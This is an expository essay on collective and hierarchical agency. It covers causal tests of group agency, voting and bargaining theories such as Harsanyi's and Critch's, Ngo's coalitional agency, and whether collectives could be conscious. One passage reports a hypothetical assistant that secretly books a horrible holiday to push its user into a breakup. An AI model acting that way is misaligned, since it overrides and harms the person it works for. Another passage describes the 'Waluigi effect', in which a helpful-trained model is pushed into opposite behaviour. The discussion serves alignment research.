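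Natural selection explains why a honeybee colony is closer to a single agent than a wheat market. Over many generations, colonies that worked well left more descendants, and policing left workers few ways to benefit by harming their colony. In a wheat market, one trader can profit from another's loss, and markets have not competed and reproduced in a way that would give traders a common aim.

People can get a similar result by design. The crews in the fishing cooperative were not relatives, but fines and a patrol held them to a common goal. They needed only an agreement and a way to enforce it, so they could also change the goal at their next meeting.

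## How can one test whether a group is a single agent?

We judged that the fishing cooperative had a goal because it responded differently to each disturbance and always ended up with ten boats. That test is informal and works only if we can guess the goal beforehand. Jan Kulveit, the alignment researcher in the dialogue *Hierarchical Agency*, admits that he doesn't yet have a satisfactory answer to what separates a real superagent from a set of agents that happen to be together.

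An exact test has to account for the fact that any behaviour fits some goal. Suppose someone claims that the crowd in a shopping centre is an agent that finds every outcome equally good. Its utility function is then constant, so whatever the crowd does is the best it could have done. No behaviour could contradict this claim, so it predicts nothing. A more specific goal can be just as empty if we choose it after seeing what the crowd did, such as the goal that each shopper end up exactly where they did.

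### Actions and rules

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Frederik Hytting Jørgensen, Sebastian Weichwald and Lewis Hammond offer the most developed test so far. They call a system a non-trivial agent only if some change elsewhere would alter its rule for acting, not just its actions. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, so its actions vary while its rule stays the same. If someone replaced the heater with an air conditioner, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold, whereas a person working the switch by hand would soon reverse her rule.

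This condition is too weak on its own. If the new air conditioner jolted the thermostat so that it switched at a different temperature, the thermostat's rule would have changed, and a constant utility function would still fit, because it fits any response. So we also need a goal that rules some responses out.

### A detailed model and a coarse one

The test compares two models of the same group. Both are causal games, diagrams that show who decides what, what each decision affects and what each player wants. A second layer of each diagram shows how each player's decision rule depends on the other players' rules and on how the world works. We solve each game by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of rules in which each player's rule is a best response to all the others.

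The detailed game has one player for each member of the group. The coarse game replaces several of these players with a single one, and a translation links the two, for example by matching the votes of a country's citizens to one national decision. We can then make a prediction in two ways:

1. Change something in the detailed game, solve it, and translate the result.
2. Translate the change first, and then solve the coarse game.

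The coarse game is a valid abstraction if both routes give the same probabilities when nothing is changed and under every change that the translation covers. If the single player in a valid coarse game rationally pursues some goal, the group is a collective agent with that goal.

The test requires correct predictions about how the group responds to changes, because observation alone often can't distinguish a goal from a habit. Suppose a shop chain raises its prices every December. It may want to profit from Christmas shoppers, or a program may raise the prices on the same date each year. We would learn which by moving the holiday and seeing whether the price rise moved with it.

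### An actor and its critic

Jørgensen and colleagues apply the test to actor-critic systems, a common design for programs that learn by trial and error. The critic's only aim is to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor's only aim is to choose the action with the highest prediction. Neither part aims for the reward itself. The critic would succeed if it correctly predicted a low reward, and the actor would succeed if it chose the action with the highest prediction, even if that prediction was too high.

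Suppose such a system decides whether to water a plant and receives a reward of 1 if the plant looks healthy the next day. The soil is damp 90 percent of the time with watering and 20 percent without. A fern looks healthy 80 percent of the time in damp soil and 30 percent in dry soil, so an accurate critic predicts 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75 for watering. For a cactus, we can reverse the fern's figures, so that it looks healthy 30 percent of the time in damp soil and 80 percent in dry soil.

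| | Predicted reward for watering | Predicted reward for not watering | Actor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fern | 0.75 | 0.40 | Water |
| Cactus | 0.35 | 0.70 | Do not water |

A coarse model with one agent that wants healthy plants makes the same predictions. It also gives the right answer for any other plant or soil, as long as the critic has learned the new figures. Jørgensen and colleagues prove this for the general case with two actions and two states.

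Their proof solves a puzzle from earlier work by Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2023). A standard method for reading incentives off a causal diagram implies that neither the actor nor the critic has any incentive to influence the state of the world, which here is the soil. Yet the system as a whole acts as if it had one. Kenton and colleagues suggested that one could also draw the system as a single agent, but they gave no argument for doing so.

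The result covers changes to the plant and the soil but not to the critic, which does not appear in the coarse model. If someone set the critic's forecasts to always favour watering, the actor would water the cactus. The pair is therefore a single agent with respect to some changes and not others, and the researcher decides which changes to include.

### When members cannot form an agent

For safety purposes, it would be useful to know in advance that a group will not become an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove one result of this kind. A group is not a non-trivial agent if it meets these conditions:

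- Each member's rule stays the same whatever happens elsewhere in the system.
- The coarse model keeps all the information to which the members respond.
- Every change in the coarse model corresponds to some change in the detailed one.

The proof starts with any two situations in the coarse model. Each corresponds to a detailed situation, and the members follow the same rules in both, so their combined rule is also the same. A non-trivial agent would have to change its rule in at least one situation, and this group never does.

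The condition about information is necessary because a coarse description can make a fixed rule seem to change. Suppose an automatic door opens for adults but not for children, and a model of it includes only whether a person approached. If adults are 90 percent of the people at an office and 20 percent at a school, the door would seem to have adapted to the school, although its rule is the same in both places.

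By this result, a colony of the ants simulated by Robinson and colleagues is not a non-trivial agent, even though we can predict which nest it will choose by assuming that it wants a good home. The simulated ants never change their standard for accepting a nest, so if dark nests began to flood, they would go on choosing them. We could extend the model over many generations so that natural selection changed the ants' standards, but then the lineage of colonies would adapt, not any one colony. Real ants may be more flexible than simulated ones.

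### A shared goal is not enough

Jørgensen and colleagues give a case in which members who want exactly the same thing do not easily pass the test. Two friends who cannot contact each other each choose between two restaurants. Each gets 2 points if they meet at the better restaurant, 1 point if they meet at the worse one, and nothing if they miss each other.

A single agent choosing for both friends would always send them to the better restaurant. But if each friend expects the other to go to the worse one, neither gains by going elsewhere alone, so meeting there is also an equilibrium. The pair fails the test because the detailed game has an outcome that the coarse game rules out.

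The pair passes if each friend instead assumes that the other will adapt to her choice. Each then goes to the better restaurant, and the single-agent model is correct. So whether a group is one agent can depend on how its members reason about one another as well as on what they want.

This flexibility is useful because real people and programs rarely calculate best responses exactly. But it also brings back the original difficulty, since almost any behaviour will fit some combination of goal and standard of rationality if a researcher can choose both after seeing it. The test is informative only if the researcher settles both first and then tries new interventions.

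### Five countries and three voting rules

In practice, a group may behave only roughly like an agent, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how well the coarse model predicts. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, in which citizens vote on how much their country will pollute. Citizen i of country c has the utility

U = aq − bq² − dQ²

where q is the country's pollution and Q is the total for all five countries. The first term is the benefit of polluting, the second makes this benefit level off and eventually fall, and the third is the harm from global pollution. The numbers a, b and d differ between citizens. The researchers then lowered a for many citizens by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might do.

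They compared three voting rules. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, citizens report their utility functions and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Payments between citizens make the rule incentive-compatible, meaning each citizen does best by reporting honestly. Under median voting, the country chooses the middle vote. Under the random dictator rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides.

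A country with three citizens shows how the rules differ. For simplicity, the example leaves out global harm and sets b to 1. The citizens' values of a are 2, 4 and 12, so their preferred levels are 1, 2 and 6. A tax lowers the third citizen's a from 12 to 6, and her preferred level from 6 to 3.

| Rule | Pollution before the tax | Pollution after the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 3 | 2 |
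| Median voting | 2 | 2 |
| Random dictator | 1, 2 or 6 | 1, 2 or 3 |

In the coarse model, each country is a single player whose utility function has the same form as a citizen's. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of changes in citizens' preferences to learn how these alter the country's preferences. They then tested its predictions on 500 new sets and compared them with a baseline that always predicts no change in pollution.

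| Rule | Error when treating countries as agents | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The first result was certain to be good. The sum of utility functions of this form has the same form, so a country under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule is exactly the kind of agent the coarse model assumes. The remaining error comes from the network's imperfect learning. The result for median voting is more informative, because a country that chooses the middle vote was not guaranteed to fit the model.

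The random dictator scores poorly more because of the lottery than because one person rules, since even someone who knew every citizen's preferences could not predict who would win the draw. A country with one permanent dictator would pass the test perfectly, because its utility function would be the dictator's. Like the company whose single owner makes every decision, it would be an agent without goals of its own. This would be visible in the network's output, because only one citizen's preferences would affect the country's.

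Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept that puts simplicity ahead of realism. They assumed the form of the countries' utility function, and assumed that changing citizens' preferences for pollution does not affect how much a country minds global pollution relative to its other concerns. Their equilibrium models do not cover groups whose members are still learning and may cycle through strategies.

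I think the baseline is a bigger weakness. It assumes nothing changes, so it is easy to beat after someone has changed the citizens' preferences. A network trained to predict pollution directly, without treating countries as agents, might do as well as the coarse model. Dennett ruled out the lectern by requiring that the intentional stance predict something we could not easily predict otherwise, and comparing the coarse model with a no-change baseline does not test that.

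The causal test also needs to require that the coarse model be better than other simple models, as the fishing crews show. We can treat the fleet before the cooperative as one agent that wants to maximise the number of second boats multiplied by the owner's gain from each. This model correctly predicts ten second boats without the harbour authority's charge and none with it, so the fleet passes the causal test for these interventions. But the goal we gave the fleet only adds up what each owner wants and leaves out the harm they do to one another, so we learn nothing from the model that we did not already know from looking at the owners.

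### Intent and chance

A reader's review posted under *Hierarchical Agency* gives another formal test, which the reviewer calls extremely simplistic. Under this test, a decision counts as intentional if it would be the unique best choice given some belief and some utility function. Requiring a unique best choice excludes constant utility functions, which make every choice equally good.

In the review's example, two players each choose heads, tails or a fair coin flip, and both choose to flip. Each player's choice to flip can be intentional. Suppose one player wants to match the other, but believes the other will play the opposite side if she picks heads or tails, and heads if she flips. She has no chance of a match if she picks a side and a one-half chance if she flips, so flipping is better than picking either side.

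If both players flip, the pair's joint choice cannot be intentional in this sense. Heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails are then equally likely, so flipping is worth the average of their values. Whatever those values are, the average cannot exceed the highest, and the players could get the highest-valued outcome for certain by choosing sides. Flipping is therefore never the pair's unique best choice. If both players choose heads, the pair has collective intent, because this would be its unique best choice if it valued only heads-heads.

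While discussing a related proposal, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy suggested that a system that makes a coin-flipping choice comes very close to handing some of its power to chance. This fits the case of the random dictator, in which a country leaves part of its decision to a lottery.

Groups that don't use chance pass the test too easily. When all ten crews bought second boats, they had collective intent by this definition, because we can suppose that the fleet valued nothing except having twenty boats. The definition applies to a single decision, so it doesn't cover what the fleet would do if circumstances changed.

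### Reaching a goal by another route

Biologists often use a test closer to the one we applied to the cooperative. McMillen and Levin (2024), in *Collective intelligence*, adopt William James's idea that intelligence is the degree to which something can reach the same goal by different means. An intelligent system looks for a way round an obstacle, whereas a bar magnet moving towards another magnet stops when something blocks its direct path.

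They apply this to groups of cells. Tadpoles whose facial organs start in the wrong places can still become normal frogs, because the organs move along unusual paths until they reach roughly the right arrangement. When surgeons graft an amphibian's tail onto its flank, the tail gradually turns into a limb. The cells at its tip become toes even though nothing is wrong in their immediate surroundings, which is good evidence that the correction happens at the level of the whole body.

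In another of their examples, the number of agents depends on which cells can exchange signals. An early bird embryo is a sheet of thousands of cells that normally develops into one animal. If temporary scratches divide the sheet, each patch begins forming its own embryo, and the result can be conjoined twins or triplets.

An advantage of the test is that it doesn't require writing down a utility function. However, a dammed river also reaches the sea by another route, once it rises enough to spill over the lowest part of the bank. We don't need to ascribe a goal to the river because gravity and the shape of the land already predict where it will go. McMillen and Levin seem to accept this kind of comparison, since they think terms such as "intelligence" are justified only if they improve prediction and control and lead to new discoveries.

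### Where does the group end?

All these tests assume that we know which things belong to the group. Some researchers, notably the neuroscientist Karl Friston, have tried to find the boundary with Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables between an inside and an outside such that, once we know their values, we can learn nothing more about the outside from the inside. For an animal, the blanket would be its senses and actions, because the world affects the animal's inner states only through its senses, and those states affect the world only through its actions.

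The usual objection is that Markov blankets are too easy to find. Suppose the manufacturers in Hayek's tin market learn about the mines only from the price and affect them only through their orders. Prices and orders then form a blanket around all the manufacturers, even if they are rivals with no common aim. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022) that blankets began as a feature of statistical models, and that treating them as real boundaries of living things requires further philosophical assumptions. A blanket may help describe an agent's boundary once we have other evidence that there is an agent, but it isn't good evidence of one by itself.

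David Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that no test can avoid choices of this sort. They consider four properties that earlier writers took to be essential to agency: having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal, and adapting. They argue that whether a system has each of these depends on the observer's frame of reference.

The agent we identify can depend on where we draw its boundary and how long we watch it. In the plant-watering system, the actor alone is an agent whose goal is high predictions from the critic, while the actor and critic together form one whose goal is healthy plants. Whether the ant colony seems to adapt depends on whether we watch it for a season or for many generations.

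Once we have fixed the boundary, the period of time and the range of interventions, whether a single-agent model predicts well is a factual question, not a matter of taste. Similarly, a passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the track, and both statements are true. We should give up only the unqualified question of whether a group is an agent.

### Does a successful prediction show that there is a mind?

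On the predictive view of agency, passing a demanding test of this kind is enough for a group to count as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues more cautiously treat the group as a black box, and do not claim that rational, goal-directed behaviour is all there is to agency. A defender of List's organisational view would want to look inside the group for the beliefs and goals themselves. Passing the test would be evidence that these exist, and stronger evidence if the group coped with changes that nobody had planned for.

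The tests provide much less evidence about experience. An actor-critic system makes the same choices whether it waters plants because it enjoys healthy ferns or because two simple programs settle into an equilibrium, so the causal test gives the same result in both cases. McMillen and Levin explicitly make no claims about the first-person experience of cell groups, although they freely describe cells as making decisions.

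Passing a test also doesn't explain how a group came to have its goal. In the simulated countries, a neural network had to learn the connection between the citizens' goals and their country's goals. The researchers could write that connection down beforehand only for the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, because under that rule a country's utility is the sum of its citizens' utilities.

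## Can one theory describe agents that are made of other agents?

A general theory of collective agents would have to explain how members' goals combine under any voting rule, not only the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, and also cover groups of groups. If our fishing cooperative joined a national federation, the federation might be an agent whose members are cooperatives that are themselves agents, each made up of crews.

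Kulveit thinks AI alignment badly needs a mathematical theory of hierarchical agency, his term for agents being made of other agents. In *Hierarchical Agency* he compares the present situation to the study of conflict before game theory. Generals, gamblers and chess players all knew something about conflict, but few people expected mathematics to help until John von Neumann and others found a common structure.

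### What Kulveit wants from a theory

Kulveit has three requirements:

- The theory should use the same kind of mathematical object for a group as for its members. He calls such a theory scale-free.
- These objects should have beliefs and goals, which may differ between levels and may concern other levels. A company might want its employees to be more loyal, for example.
- The theory should be rich enough for real cases, including conflicts between levels and groups that gain agency at their members' expense.

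The last requirement is harder than it looks. In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit gives the example of a cult whose members serve it and approve of doing so. Their utility functions match the cult's almost perfectly, but they seem to have lost some of their ability to act for themselves. Cancer is roughly the opposite, because a part gains at the expense of the whole. In a good family, both the family and its members can do more than they could otherwise.

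Kulveit thinks existing theories each cover part of how agents made of other agents work. Game theory works well for agents on one level, such as competing companies. Voting theory describes how members' preferences lead to a decision, but the decision is a different kind of object from a voter, and the theory can't easily be used to describe what a group wants from its members. Market models include influence in both directions, since traders move prices and prices guide traders. But these traders interact only through bids, whereas real people also advise one another and make private deals.

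### A person as a collective

*The self-unalignment problem* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) applies the same idea to one person. A person often wants conflicting things, so it is unclear what an AI system aligned with that person should do. Kulveit and Hadshar model a person as a set of parts that have different goals but share a picture of the world, together with a process that turns the parts' wishes into actions. An AI system could then serve the result of this process, the parts themselves, or a learned copy of the whole arrangement.

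An AI assistant can go wrong whether it serves only your request or serves your parts. Suppose you ask an assistant to make you more productive at work. Your friends, family and hobbies compete with work for your attention, so an assistant that serves only the request might make you care less about them. Now suppose you ask an assistant that serves your parts to book a holiday with your partner. After simulating years of your inner dialogue, it concludes that you would rather break up, so it books somewhere horrible to make that happen.

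In the third case, the assistant learns to represent the parts, the process and the picture of the world. If its developers then make it more capable, some parts may gain more than others, and the outcome could depend more on how the system develops than on what you originally wanted.

The review of *Hierarchical Agency* that gave the coin-flipping example also suggests that we might not need to worry about a person's parts if a theory showed that we can treat the person as a single agent. Treating you as a single agent is probably good enough when you ask for directions to the station. It doesn't help with the request about productivity, because treating you as one agent who wants to work more causes the problem.

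### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave the standard account of how members' goals combine. His theorem, from 1955, rests on these assumptions:

- Each member prefers whichever option gives the highest average utility.
- The group does the same with a utility function of its own.
- Everyone uses the same probabilities.
- If every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group, and if every member prefers one of them, so does the group.

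The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Suppose one outcome is worth 10 to Alice and nothing to Bob, a second is worth nothing to Alice and 10 to Bob, and a third is worth 5 to each. A fair coin toss between the first two is worth 5 on average to each of them, so both are indifferent between the toss and the third outcome, and the group must be too. The group values the toss at the average of its values for the first two outcomes, so it must value the third at that average and cannot give it extra value for being equal.

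Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who left OpenAI to work independently, uses an example about cakes to argue that this is too restrictive. Alice and Bob each want as many cakes as possible, and each additional cake is worth as much to them as the one before. If they have ten cakes to divide, the group's utility is as follows.

| Weights (Alice, Bob) | All to Alice | Five each | All to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
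| 0.6, 0.4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

If the weights differ, one person gets all the cakes. If they are equal, the group doesn't care who gets them, and a baker could persuade it to give Bob every cake by adding a single crumb to his share.

These extremes depend on how Alice and Bob value cakes. If the value each person gets is the square root of the number of cakes they receive, each extra cake adds less value than the last, and equal weights favour an even split (a total value of 4.5, against 3.2 if one person gets everything).

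Two people can also both expect to gain from giving everything to one of them, if they agree to it before they know which one it will be. Suppose a fair coin flip decides each day which person the bakery can supply more cheaply, and the day's budget buys 12 cakes for that person or 10 for the other. If the whole budget always goes to the person who is cheaper to supply, each averages 6 cakes a day. If they split the budget evenly, each averages 5.5.

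Ngo accepts this reasoning for ideal bargainers. But Alice and Bob would then have reasons to lie about their costs, and whoever learnt that the other would get all the cakes from then on would have a reason to leave. Ngo thinks these problems are signs that the standard theory has left out something important about how agents combine, though its defenders can call them practical difficulties.

### Preferring a coin toss

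Alice and Bob might prefer to toss a coin for the cakes, but a group that maximises expected utility can never prefer a toss to both of its results. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant thinks a rational agent can have this preference, so in *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* he rejects the independence axiom, one of the assumptions from which von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility theory. The axiom requires an agent that is indifferent between A and B to remain indifferent after we mix each with the same chance of C.

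Let A be "Alice gets the cakes" and B be "Bob gets them". Let C be the same as A, and mix it with each of them at a probability of one-half. Mixing A with A leaves A, while mixing B with A gives a coin toss between Alice and Bob. So a group that is indifferent between A and B must also be indifferent between A and the toss. A rule that maximises the product of Alice's and Bob's average utilities would instead give the toss a value of 5 × 5 = 25 and either outright result a value of 10 × 0 = 0.

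Others might be able to exploit such a group. If the toss favours Alice, the group would rather toss again, and it might pay a small fee for each new toss. It can avoid this by treating the first toss as final. *On The Independence Axiom* argues that agents that violate the axiom need not be irrational or exploitable, and links them to updateless decision theory, in which an agent keeps to the plan that looked best at the start. This is a good reply for a single mind that can hold itself to a plan, but Alice and Bob are still two people, and whoever loses the toss may want to back out.

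### When members disagree about the facts

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, dropped Harsanyi's assumption that everyone uses the same probabilities. Two players, perhaps countries or a married couple, agree on how a machine will act for them. Their agreement is Pareto optimal if no other would look better to one of them without looking worse to the other. Critch proved that under any such agreement, the machine chooses each action to maximise

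w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂]

Here w₁ and w₂ are fixed starting weights, and P₁(o) is the probability the first player assigned to the machine's observations so far, given its actions. E₁[U₁] is the utility the first player would now expect by her own beliefs. The second player's terms are defined the same way. A player whose predictions come true therefore gains influence over the machine's goals.

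In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them and half a cake is worth 20. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will look green. They agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this deal, compared with 20 from sharing.

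If the weights start equal and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. A robot with fixed weights could not carry out the deal, because it would give Alice the whole cake only if her weight were at least two-thirds, and with that weight it would never give Bob the whole cake.

The arithmetic is the same as in the bet between the optimist and the sceptic, where the better forecaster ended up with more money. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, neither gains influence, and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum.

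Kulveit and Hadshar call this solution "somewhat cruel". If part of a person has goals that are hard to work out, that part may have less capacity left for prediction, and it would then lose influence even if its goals were worthwhile. The loss can also be fast. If the robot saw three red cakes in a row and the players' forecasts stayed the same, Alice's weight would be 729 times Bob's.

Critch points out that Pareto optimality is not enough for a fair deal, since a machine that serves only the first player is also Pareto optimal. He also assumes that the players know each other's beliefs, and he leaves open how to stop them from misreporting their beliefs and goals.

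### Active inference

Active inference, a neuroscience theory developed by Karl Friston and others, offers a rival starting point. It holds that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense. The higher layers of the brain send predictions down, and the lower layers send back only the errors. If you expect to be holding a cup of tea and you aren't, you can remove the error by changing your expectation or by picking up the cup. In this theory, a goal is an expectation so rigid that changing the world is easier than giving up the expectation.

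In the interview, Kulveit gives the example of body temperature. Evolution may have fixed an expectation of being warm, so a person who gets cold cannot simply learn to expect being cold. Instead, she learns over time to expect to be wearing a sweater in cold weather, and so she puts one on. Without such fixed expectations, the theory would predict that people mainly seek predictable surroundings.

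Filan objects that beliefs and wishes should respond to errors in different ways. Someone who wants a cup in front of him shouldn't be satisfied by looking at a picture of one. A more detailed expectation that included the cup's weight and warmth would rule out the picture, but the theory would then have to explain where that expectation came from.

Kulveit is attracted to active inference because it expresses beliefs and goals as the same kind of thing, with influence running both up and down. Active inference can also reproduce expected utility theory, provided we ignore the value of gathering information. We represent a goal as a probability for each outcome and use the logarithm of that probability as the outcome's utility. The agent then acts to maximise expected utility.

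Ngo thinks the theory lacks an account of conflict inside an agent. We know how to model bargaining and threats between two agents, but not between two goals within one active inference agent. This means the theory treats one level differently from the others, so it isn't scale-free.

### Coalitional agency

Ngo (2025) proposes joining the two approaches in a theory he calls coalitional agency. On this view, an agent is made of subagents that both cooperate and compete, and these subagents are made of smaller ones.

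A defender of the standard theory has a strong argument against this. If two AI systems merge, they should want an agreement that can't be made better for one without making it worse for the other, since any other agreement wastes possible gains. Critch's proof then implies that the merged system must maximise some weighted sum of their expected utilities.

Ngo replies that such an agreement has to specify what to do in every possible situation, and real bargainers cannot foresee them all. They would do better to agree on a method of making decisions. For example, two people can agree that one will cut the cake and the other will choose a piece, which works even for cakes that neither has seen yet. This method is also incentive-compatible, because a person who cuts unevenly can expect to get the smaller piece.

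A weighted average often fails this test. Suppose a group averages two members' forecasts. One believes the chance of rain is 60 percent and knows that the other will report 40. By reporting 80, she can move the average from 50 to 60. Ngo suggests separate procedures for beliefs, actions and values:

1. For beliefs, the subagents use a prediction market, whose prices serve as the whole agent's beliefs.
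2. For actions, they hold auctions. A subagent bids for the right to carry out a plan and receives whatever reward the plan earns, so it has no reason to bid more than it expects to earn.
3. For values, they vote by random ballot, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote.

Actions need a different procedure because a trader can profit from predicting one small part of a plan, but whoever carries out the plan has to control all of it. Filan notes that a known design that uses auctions gives every subagent some cash so that an unlucky one can eventually bid again.

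Outcomes cannot correct values, just as they could not correct the sceptic's taste for mushrooms. Under a random ballot, a voter who makes no deals does best by naming her favourite option. Suppose Alice and Bob each have half the votes, each gets 10 from their own favourite and nothing from the other's, and a compromise is worth 7 to both. Each gets 5 on average if both vote for their favourites, but 7 if both vote for the compromise.

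This gives them a reason to form a coalition, and coalitions can combine into larger ones. But if Bob has switched, Alice can expect 8.5 by going back to her favourite, so they need a way to enforce the deal. Ngo also admits that voters who can bargain have a reason to start from extreme positions to win concessions.

A random ballot resembles the random dictator rule, under which the simulated countries were hard to predict as single agents. Ngo's proposal may avoid this problem because it doesn't require drawing a ballot. The agent could use the whole set of probabilities as its goal and judge plans by how closely their results match it.

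Ngo conjectures that expected utility maximisers who bargain over procedures would often arrive at something like this arrangement. He sees Critch's theorem as evidence, since players who bet their influence on their predictions are using something close to a prediction market. The theorem supports the use of prediction markets but is little evidence for auctions or ballots.

### Agents as probabilities

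The main formal progress since then is *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025). Like active inference, it represents an agent by the probabilities the agent assigns to outcomes. The agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of that probability. A member benefits from joining a group if its average utility is higher under the group's probabilities than under its own.

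Suppose two members favour pizza for dinner. The first gives pizza a probability of 0.90, curry 0.08 and noodles 0.02. The second gives pizza 0.90, curry 0.02 and noodles 0.08. We can combine their probabilities by averaging them, which Lee and colleagues call linear pooling. In logarithmic pooling with equal weights, we multiply the two probabilities for each dish, take the square root, and rescale the results to add up to one. For curry, the square root is √(0.08 × 0.02) = 0.04, which becomes 0.041 after rescaling.

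| | Pizza | Curry | Noodles | Average utility of each member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member alone | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | −0.375 |
| Second member alone | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.375 |
| Linear pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.417 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.918 | 0.041 | 0.041 | −0.360 |

Both members gain from logarithmic pooling because it makes their shared favourite more likely. Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling cannot benefit one member without harming another. They explain that it amounts to a random dictatorship, in which each member may have to accept the other's choice.

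They also prove that even logarithmic pooling cannot benefit both members of a pair with different beliefs when there are only two outcomes. Suppose the members give pizza probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8. The pooled probability falls between these figures, so pizza becomes less likely than the second member wanted, and she loses. With three or more outcomes, some groups can benefit all their members, but others cannot, whatever weights they use.

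The theory meets Kulveit's first requirement. A group is the same kind of object as a member, and replacing a member with subagents whose pooled probabilities match its own doesn't change the group's probabilities. Lee and colleagues also prove that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses, which bears on Kulveit's hope of defining what it would mean for a superagent to be kind to its subagents. For example, a company might gain from a merger while its research department is worse off.

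They also apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", in which a language model trained to be helpful becomes easier to push into the opposite behaviour. They treat the model as a pool of personas. If training gives a helpful persona more weight but must keep the model's overall behaviour almost unchanged, either similar personas must lose weight or an opposing persona must gain it. They prove that, for small changes, bringing out the opposing persona and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than only strengthening the helpful one. They caution that these personas are components of a mathematical model and need not match identifiable parts of a real network.

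This caution matters because they also prove that we can split any agent into as many different subagents as we like, so we cannot use the theory alone to determine which subagents a person or a language model really has. Treating probabilities as utilities is also questionable outside neural network training, since someone who expects rain may not want it. And there is no obvious way to express a company's wish for more loyal employees in the theory.

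### Would a coalition last?

Some critics expect coalitions to collapse into rule by one member. Subagents that accept lotteries could choose a leader at random, who could then maximise its own utility. Ngo answers that this is usually wasteful. In the random ballot example, a random leader gives Alice and Bob 5 each on average, while the compromise gives them 7. He grants that coalitions can collapse, as democracies sometimes become dictatorships, but he thinks dictatorships tend to lose to countries that remain coalitions.

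The first part of this answer is convincing when members can enforce a compromise. The historical part is much weaker, because democracies have been common for only a few centuries, and one critic argues that their advantage may disappear once AI can do most people's work. Critch's theorem also shows that one member can gain almost complete control of a coalition without a coup, if it keeps predicting better than the others.

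Ngo accepts that the difference between a coalition and a single utility maximiser would disappear for a perfect planner, just as a chess program that calculates far enough ahead can ignore the rules of thumb that human players need. But he thinks real agents, including AI systems well beyond human ability, will still need subagents that can object to a clever plan on grounds the planner doesn't understand. Whether he is right depends on how soon perfect planning becomes worthwhile, which nobody has measured.

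Another objection is that what selection acts on may matter more than how an agent is organised. A company can plan ten years ahead only if no rival can bankrupt it sooner, and ants in a colony cooperate because selection acts on the colony as a whole. A theory that treats every level alike would miss these differences. But the critic concedes that selection does not explain how millions of people built a country that sent astronauts to the Moon. The two approaches may also answer different questions, since a theory of coalitions could describe which arrangements are possible and selection could explain which survive.

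Nobody has proved Ngo's conjecture, and this is the most serious difficulty. He calls his own account vague and tentative, and Kulveit calls the search for a theory of hierarchical agency "a moonshot project". A proof would have to cover members who can lie about their goals and who must choose a procedure before they know what decisions they will face. Harsanyi's theorem assumes the members' utilities are known, Critch's assumes their beliefs are known, and Lee and colleagues assume the probabilities that represent each member are given.

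## Could a collective be conscious, and would its interests count?

We could fully explain how a company's goals arise from its members' goals and still not know whether the company feels anything. Many philosophers who accept that groups can be agents think these groups feel nothing. In 1978, Ned Block imagined the people of China exchanging signals in a network that imitates the neurons of a human brain. He thinks it would be absurd to call this nation conscious. He concludes that consciousness requires human biology or something like it, as well as the right pattern of signals.

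The example works only if our sense of absurdity is a good guide. List cites a study in which people were much less willing to attribute feelings than intentions to groups, but also a later one suggesting that this intuition depends partly on culture.

### Schwitzgebel's argument

In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2014), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that materialists should distrust the intuition. Materialists hold that people are conscious because of how the matter in them is organised, and not because of an immaterial soul. His argument has five steps:

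1. Rabbits are conscious.
2. Aliens that behaved much as we do would be conscious, even if their bodies worked very differently.
3. Some of these aliens could have bodies whose parts are scattered in space, and it would be mere prejudice to deny them consciousness for that reason.
4. Scattered beings no cleverer than rabbits could therefore be conscious too.
5. The United States has the features that materialists usually think make a being conscious.

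If all this is right, the United States probably has a stream of experience of its own, besides the experiences of its people.

Schwitzgebel invents two species to support the steps about aliens. Supersquids are as clever as people, but most of their brain is in their thousand tentacles. They can detach the tentacles and send them off to hunt, while light signals keep the brain working as one. Antheads look like woolly mammoths, talk slowly and love Shakespeare. Their heads and humps contain ten million insects instead of neurons, and no single insect understands Shakespeare. If antheads joined our schools and companies, we would surely take them to be conscious, and Schwitzgebel thinks materialists would have no good reason to change their minds when they learned about the insects.

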